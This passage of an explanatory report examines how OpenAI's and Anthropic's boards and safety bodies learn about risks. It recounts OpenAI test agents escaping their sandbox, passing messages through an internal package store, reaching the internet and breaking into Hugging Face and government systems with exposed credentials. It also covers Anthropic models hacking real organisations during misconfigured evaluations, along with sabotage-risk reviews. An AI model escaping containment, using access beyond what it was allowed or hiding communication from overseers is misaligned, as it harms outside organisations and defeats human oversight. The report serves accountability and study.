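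The case for personal conduct as the cause is stronger. The ownership of the Startup Fund and the alleged misstatement about McCauley's opinion had no obvious connection with shipping a model sooner. Sutskever also accused Altman of telling him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei made at OpenAI, which he left at the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT started the present race. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing the staff documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei now runs Anthropic and is hardly neutral, and OpenAI already had an investor to satisfy in 2019, when Microsoft put in its first billion dollars. But it is hard to blame the race for conduct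 alleged to have happened before it began.

Altman's habits and commercial incentives are also hard to separate as causes, because no successor served long enough to show whether the board would have been better informed without him. McCauley's remark that others copied Altman could mean that his habits spread, or that his colleagues were responding to the same incentives.

Competition had a clearer effect on what happened after the directors found out. Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's whole staff because they were worth so much to a company competing in AI, and the share sale was so valuable because investors expected OpenAI to beat its competitors. Those pressures would have worked against the board even if every report it received had been accurate.

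## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: the safety committee and the agent incidents

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then OpenAI's board had a safety committee with explicit power to stop a release, which it had lacked during the crisis of 2023. Some staff had seen agents breaking out of their restrictions more than six weeks before the attack, and two employees had warned executives that the tests lacked proper monitoring. There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about any of this before the attack.

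### The committee and its right to information

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned and the safety team they led was dissolving. According to PYMNTS, the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee, which made recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, therefore sat on the committee that was supposed to scrutinise his safety decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The company said the committee could delay a launch.

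In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California coordinated their reviews of the plan, and each obtained commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which Attorney General Kathy Jennings agreed not to object. The safety committee stays with the nonprofit. It can review safety practices in both developing and deploying models, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

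The conditions also cover access to information. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the business, whose meetings he may attend as an observer. He receives everything regularly shared with the directors of the business, plus any other information they receive about safety and security. This does not help him if managers tell those directors nothing about an incident. The nonprofit also has access to the business's models and employees, so the committee could question testers directly if it knows whom to ask and about what.

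Delaware's summary does not specify who prepares the committee's information. Much of it comes from managers. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said that company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) again said that management regularly briefs the committee. Briefings scheduled around releases also leave out some dangerous models. The model that did the most to attack Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch decision would have brought it before the committee.

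Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), joined in September 2026. He should be able to interpret raw test results without a manager's summary, which few outside directors can do.

### Less time for safety tests

Reports that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests began soon after the committee was founded. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o, launched that May, into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the results were in. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

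In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 remembered having six months, while some testers of the newer o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition and said that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the final ones.

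Automation plausibly explains some of the time saved, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. It less convincingly explains time saved on the slower work of finding out what a determined expert can get a model to do. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. A week of testing would have missed them, even if managers had reported the results candidly to the committee.

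### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI said it ran these tests in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show a model's true ability. Agents (models given tools to carry out tasks) were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could fetch software through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted internally.

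In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. In July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them to begin breaking into the company's systems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the activity against Hugging Face.

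The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The dates of the contacts with Hugging Face, 16 and 20 July, come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | An internal team that observed both |
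| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the internal network | Responders, who trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload Artifactory, and responders find that agents have gained administrator control of it | Leaders of the security response |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs | |
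| 8–13 July | Agents get back onto the internet and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face's production systems | No one has said that they knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | Staff who contact Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI is affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads to the agents. OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learns that it already has, because the attackers used them | Security staff |
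| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility | The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the review |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | |

Two groups of staff had come across the message board by the end of June, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the message board's existence was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. Those leaders could see a compromised server, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had the server rebuilt, which unintentionally wiped the message board. Agents were back online the day after testing resumed.

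OpenAI admitted that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response, and this admission is central to both *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). The failure is closer to honest error than to shading. Nothing published suggests that the team in May or the responders in June concealed what they saw. They seem to have treated it as a local problem, and OpenAI had no reliable way to combine observations from different teams.

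But the published evidence cannot rule out pressure on the people involved. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have thought it harmless, or may have hesitated to interrupt a run that colleagues needed to finish. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. An outsider would need that reasoning to choose between the two explanations.

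The outside investigation does not fill this gap either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period is sensible for studying how the agents behaved during the attack, but it leaves out May, the alert of 27 June and the response of 5 July, when a warning could still have gone up the reporting chain in time. Senator Richard Blumenthal cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the incident, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026).

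### What reached the committee

Everything known about the information the committee receives dates from after the attack. In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI promised a review with the committee's oversight and said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that a spokesperson repeated the point about oversight three days later. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would also give its completed findings to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses risks under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

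No public source shows whether the committee had heard about the May message board, the June alert or the 5 July server compromise before Hugging Face was attacked. Its minutes are private, so it may have. The leaders of the security response probably did not tell the committee about the message board, because they did not understand it themselves.

By 5 July, however, those leaders knew that OpenAI's own agents had seized administrator control of an internal server. That was clearly a near miss, which Kolt and colleagues think developers should report to governments. Only six days separated its discovery from the break-in at Hugging Face, so a routine quarterly or even monthly report to the committee would have arrived too late. A committee can hear about such events in time only if the company requires staff to report certain kinds of incident to it immediately. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds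 of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI has since promised faster escalation, and a pause in certain activities when staff cannot quickly explain a security alert. But escalation to an executive helps the committee only if the executive passes the news on.

### Two employees and a release date

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, which DT Next republished, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed. Others had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and the two said managers dismissed these questions or acted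 on them too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said that it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. His published comments do not address the email exchange.

The Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so its evidence is stronger than recollection alone. But it did not name the employees or publish the dates of the emails, and it paraphrased the executives' reply instead of quoting it. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article acknowledges.

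If the paraphrase is accurate, this is the clearest case at OpenAI of executives rejecting a safety warning because of a deadline. It does not quite show that competition was the reason. The executives reportedly cited a release date, but a company without rivals would also have release dates, and the prototype behind most of the attack had none. The link to rivals comes from an outsider, Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security, who said OpenAI "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure".

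No public source shows whether the executives told the committee about the emails. An executive who has answered a complaint may well consider it closed and see no reason to send it to the directors. According to the Times, Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved, so he would have been the wrong person for the committee to rely on for news about security. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the board should be liable if it did nothing about management. The directors almost certainly knew about the emails once the article appeared.

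Employees can in principle write to the committee directly, but events since the attack may have discouraged them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety staff, some or all of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The reasons for the dismissals are disputed, as they were when OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024.

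David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left voluntarily. In an essay for The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that the company fixes safety problems only after they emerge. He thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of approach, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. His account fits the emails, although he described the company's culture and did not identify a particular message that failed to reach the board.

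### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was late to discover another intrusion. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. According to BOL News, officials said that the agent had reached public and non-public files, but that there was no evidence it had accessed personal medical information.

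OpenAI took at least a month to notice what its agent had done, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. The first delay was a failure of monitoring. Because of it, OpenAI did not yet know about the portal on 28 July, when it wrote that it had found only a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, and it could not have told the committee. The second delay is harder to excuse, because the company had the information and was already notifying other organisations, though it may have needed the time to establish what the agent had read. No public source shows whether the committee learned of the access in August, in September or from the Australian announcement.

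OpenAI found more cases as it searched its records. It disclosed in September that agents had entered a Census Bureau system with login details they had found online, copied public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and tried unsuccessfully to reach the Education Department's civil rights office. The Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had breached or tried to breach outside organisations or otherwise misbehaved.

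OpenAI's rivals were also late to learn what their agents had done. According to the Times, Google's and Meta's models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. Meta had disclosed its incident by 26 August, within about five weeks of OpenAI's first disclosure. Google's incident probably became public later, since a Reuters article of 10 September, carried by CNA, listed Anthropic and Meta as having had similar breaches but not Google, and the Times added Google on 29 September. These dates don't show how long either company's directors waited to be told. But because several companies had the same kind of failure, it is difficult to blame on Altman's character or OpenAI's habits alone. Kokotajlo told the Times the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, because of its poor security and careless training, though he thought the other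 companies were not much better. All of them were racing to build stronger models and testing a kind of agent that nobody had much experience containing, so the pattern fits both competitive pressure and honest error.

### Pauses, a shelved model and faster disclosure

After the attack, OpenAI made several decisions that set it back in the race. It delayed large training runs, quarantined the prototype and accepted restrictions that slowed its research. In late September, after an agent got past new safeguards and reached the internet, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release the newest of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

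The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that bad news can get past OpenAI's managers. Researchers produced an unwelcome result shortly before a planned October launch, the result reached people with the power to act on it, and they gave up the launch. If competitive pressure always distorted reports, someone in the reporting chain would have changed the result to "further testing under way".

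But OpenAI was already facing subpoenas, a Senate inquiry and front-page coverage when it shelved the model, so another escape by its agents could have harmed it more than a late release. The decision shows that managers can heed warnings when they have strong reasons to, but not whether they would under ordinary conditions. It also doesn't show whether the committee played a part, because the Times attributed the decision to the researchers' concerns and did not mention the committee, which can block a release by itself. The earlier pauses did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. AFP reported that it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, on 3 September.

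In mid-September OpenAI also changed how it publishes cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It had previously collected several cases before publishing them, but its new policy is to report each one quickly, even before it has fully fixed the problem. Financial Express listed the first six with their discovery dates: one on 16 April, three on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August. OpenAI therefore published them between about five weeks and five months after discovering them. One of the May cases was the use of Artifactory to pass messages, which OpenAI first made public at Black Hat on 5 August, 72 days after discovering it.

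Later disclosure was much faster. The agent that evaded the new safeguards did so on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI had published an account by 25 September. Quick publication helps directors as well as the public, because it gives directors a second account to compare with their briefings. Outsiders can challenge that account, and managers would find it awkward to contradict in private. OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish, and it can publish only after someone notices the behaviour.

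### The state investigations

State attorneys general can demand the internal documents that would show what the committee knew. A coalition of 42 of them was already investigating OpenAI before the attack. On 12 June 2026 it served the company with a subpoena about advertising, users' data, the treatment of minors and other consumer matters, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). That month Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had released an unsafe product and ignored warnings about it.

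The attack brought new inquiries. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026), Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena, accusing the company of a complete lack of oversight. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit foundation and board members, so the demand extends beyond what managers hold. One of its 16 requests is for the identity of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The answer could lead investigators to warnings that never reached the directors. But employees could also keep quiet about future concerns if they learn that raising one may put their names in a state's files.

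California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September. At the end of the month he served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena does not mean that investigators have found any violation, as Tom's Hardware noted in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. In CBS News's *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI said that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Florida went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight.

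*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that the state's Department of Justice had served its own investigative subpoena on the company, a year after Delaware accepted the restructuring. Jennings's office is unusually well placed to ask about the safety committee because it negotiated the committee's power to halt releases and its chair's right to information. The office would need the briefings Kolter received between 26 May and 11 July to find out whether that right made any difference.

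## Anthropic: risk reports written by the company and checked by outsiders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust a written assessment of the models' dangers and publishes most of it. METR has reviewed parts of these assessments with access to evidence that the public cannot see. Outsiders can therefore compare some of what Anthropic's managers told their directors with what METR found. They cannot do this for OpenAI, because its briefings to its safety committee are private.

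### The trust, the officer and the anonymous channel

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, intending it to eventually elect most of the company's directors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. They influence the company through the directors they elect and through a few powers over risk reporting that the company's safety framework gives them, but they do not run it.

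Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, proposes changes to it, and receives staff complaints that the company has broken it. These duties conflict, because an officer who has approved a release is badly placed to judge a complaint about it.

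Anthropic has partly dealt with the conflict. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on complaints, proven or not, and prompt notice of any proven complaint that involves a material safety risk. According to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company published a revised reporting policy in March 2026 that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

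The rule on complaints mentions the board but not the trust. The trustees receive regular briefings on evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses, but the policy has required these briefings only since April 2026. If a complaint concerned the managers who give the briefings, the trustees would probably have to hear of it from a director.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework, which the company has since rewritten, scored highest at 34 per cent, against a median of 18 per cent, and was the only one to describe an executive risk officer's role in detail. The scores measure written commitments, so they cannot show whether the officer has ever stopped anything.

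### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. It defines this as a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that exists when AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own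 are as good. So if Anthropic expects a careless rival to build a similar model within weeks, the policy does not require it to wait. In April, Anthropic amended the policy to make clear that it may still pause in other circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic attributed the change to competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

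By Anthropic's own account, competitive pressure influenced its rules. That doesn't establish whether it influenced the reports, and the new rules may even make honest reporting easier. The old promise gave managers a strong reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. They have less reason to avoid it now, because such a finding seldom forces them to do anything. But a candid report is less useful to a board if the company's rules attach few consequences to it.

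Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some that it uses only internally.

### How a risk report reaches the board

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. The board and the trust receive the report only after both managers have approved it. It comes with the managers' decisions and the internal criticism.

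Including the criticism is a safeguard because it shows directors what the authors' colleagues doubted. At least 200 employees also receive the report without redactions. Anyone who misdescribed an internal test would risk being caught, because some of those readers may have run it. Until July 2026, the policy required the company to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic then narrowed the group, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

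A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as additional oversight for special cases. The rule also gives managers an incentive to rate risks as low. The two managers can decide alone if they judge the absolute risk to be low, but they need approval from both bodies if they judge it to be high and want to proceed because competitors will.

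The rule on outside review has a similar weakness. Anthropic must commission a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. GovAI calls the capability requirement a very high bar. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not get all their revenue from Anthropic and similar companies.

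An outside reviewer normally receives the report within a week of when the board does and has 30 days to respond. The directors can therefore finish discussing a report before they learn what the reviewer thinks is wrong with it. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing the review first.

### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic published the first report under version 3.0 in February 2026. In it, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the tests of this ability that they were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

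METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the survey. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal critique of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and details of how it followed up with participants. METR could also use material from an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

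The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a probability below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not show that the chance was very low.

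Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic sent them direct messages, then wrote that they had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its risk report, the company stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one.

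METR also criticised the follow-up. Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and employees may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in conversation than to select it on a form. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The questionnaire's wording could also have influenced staff, since it described the survey as a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out and included a table of questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

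Most of these faults would make the model look less capable, as deliberate slanting would. But Anthropic had disclosed the five dissenting answers in the document it published with Opus 4.6, and it told METR about the missing one, which a company trying to hide the disagreement would be unlikely to do. More likely, people who expected a reassuring result designed a survey that made one easy to get.

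The survey also missed part of the danger. Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically well before full automation. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research might already move dangerously fast.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 reassured it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. A director who read the report in February did not have the evidence from those months.

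METR began its review on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and published the review on 8 May. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and to specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements, a word the report had left out, so it dropped two objections from an updated version of the review. It kept the more important ones, about the 50 per cent option, the follow-up messages and acceleration short of full automation, because rewording the report would not fix them.

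Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed publication without redactions. It had also let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

### What Anthropic keeps from the public

METR has had wider access to Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the danger that a model secretly works against its developers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) cut passages that it thought would help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets with too little public benefit. It showed the passages to METR and an internal team of critics, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate.

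For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gave METR the full text of its sabotage report, including five passages withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. This kind of exchange can make a report more accurate because the reviewer can compare what the company published with what it cut.

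### Breaches and a corrected rating

Anthropic has also disclosed failures that no outsider had found. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some test tasks without amending the policy, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. The fourth failure matters most because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts.

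Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report. To address lateness, it doubled the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but Anthropic both admitted the breach and relaxed the rule it had broken, so a governance body that later heard only that compliance had improved would get the wrong impression.

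Anthropic made a much more serious admission in the report it published on 14 August 2026. Since May 2025 the company had used filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not work on the platforms where contractors talked to the models and rated their answers. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges during the eleven months this lasted. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached reviewers.

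Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

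When Anthropic wrote its February report, it had not considered that risk could arise on these platforms. It rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low, then in August retroactively raised that rating to low. The board and the trust had therefore received an assessment that was too optimistic, although the people who wrote it apparently believed it. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons. It probably would have missed the gap even if it had, because it was examining what Anthropic knew, and Anthropic did not know about the gap.

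In April 2026 a tip from an outsider led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an access key and used its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

These disclosures are the best argument for Anthropic's design. A duty to publish regular reports led the company to put its mistakes in writing, and later readers can hold it to what it wrote. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because the company had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumed that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, a caveat that applies to any voluntary disclosure.

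### Tests that attacked real organisations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

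Zvi wrote that models had unintended access to the internet on 141,006 occasions, and that Anthropic noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. If OpenAI's 21 July disclosure about Hugging Face prompted the review, Anthropic's executives learned of their own incidents in the last ten days of July, about three months after the affected tests began. They could not have told the board or the trust before then.

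The policy does not obviously require anyone to tell the directors such news quickly. Anthropic promises to notify them promptly of a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, but a badly configured test may not breach the policy. The policy's main thresholds cover weapons, misaligned models and automated research, with no separate category for hacking. The trust might hear about a test incident in a regular briefing, if managers thought it relevant.

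In its August report, Anthropic responded to the incidents by raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people had disagreed about the change. A company that always slanted its reports in favour of its products, particularly one preparing to sell shares, would have kept the "very low" rating. But the change had little practical effect on Anthropic, since a "low" rating neither halts a release nor requires the board's approval.

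### Claude as reviewer and rater

The public knows about that disagreement because Anthropic had one of its own models review the August report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the section candid and largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when the company could have published a less specific account.

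Anthropic published the review and accepted the criticisms as fair. It said it could have addressed some of them in more detail if it had had more time. The lack of time may have had nothing to do with rivals. The policy requires a report to be published within 30 days of the date it covers, so a report covering 15 July was due by 14 August. Managers could have picked a later date for the report to cover, but then the directors would have waited longer for it.

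A model with access to a company's internal messages can check a draft against far more evidence than a human reviewer could read in a day. It is not independent, because Anthropic trained it, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish the result. Its criticisms are more believable than its reassurances, as with a manager's report.

The same problem affects Anthropic's index of automated research. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic was open about its method and noted that its own models had made the ratings. A regularly updated index is also closer than a survey of 16 people to the early indicators METR had asked for.

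The direction of any bias in the index is harder to predict. A high figure impresses investors and customers, but it also suggests that Anthropic is approaching the threshold for automated research, which would bring stricter duties. Outside researchers could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

### Who sets the thresholds

Anthropic can also change the level at which a result counts as dangerous. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which had covered models that could significantly help people make such weapons and now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help such people but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. JPMorgan similarly reduced a reported trading risk in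 2012 by changing the model used to measure it.

Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays at its usual pace, perhaps because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this difficult to define.

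Zvi thought the new research threshold reasonable but worried that the weapons threshold now covered only one route to disaster. He accepted that a company must sometimes relax its rules, since otherwise it could never risk making them strict. But he objected that companies relax them too easily, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

In Anthropic's favour, the board must approve every change to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each version with a list of changes. Directors therefore know when a threshold changes. They may find it harder to judge whether it changed because the science improved or because a model would otherwise fail, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes and also oversee the evidence.

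The trust could ask an outsider to settle such doubts, but The Next Web reported that it had not requested a review of the August report. The trustees may have been satisfied with their briefings, or may have had little time, since they had gained the power to request one less than four months earlier. For that report, they relied on the managers they are supposed to oversee, and outsiders don't know how hard the trustees questioned them.

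### Evaluators inside the company

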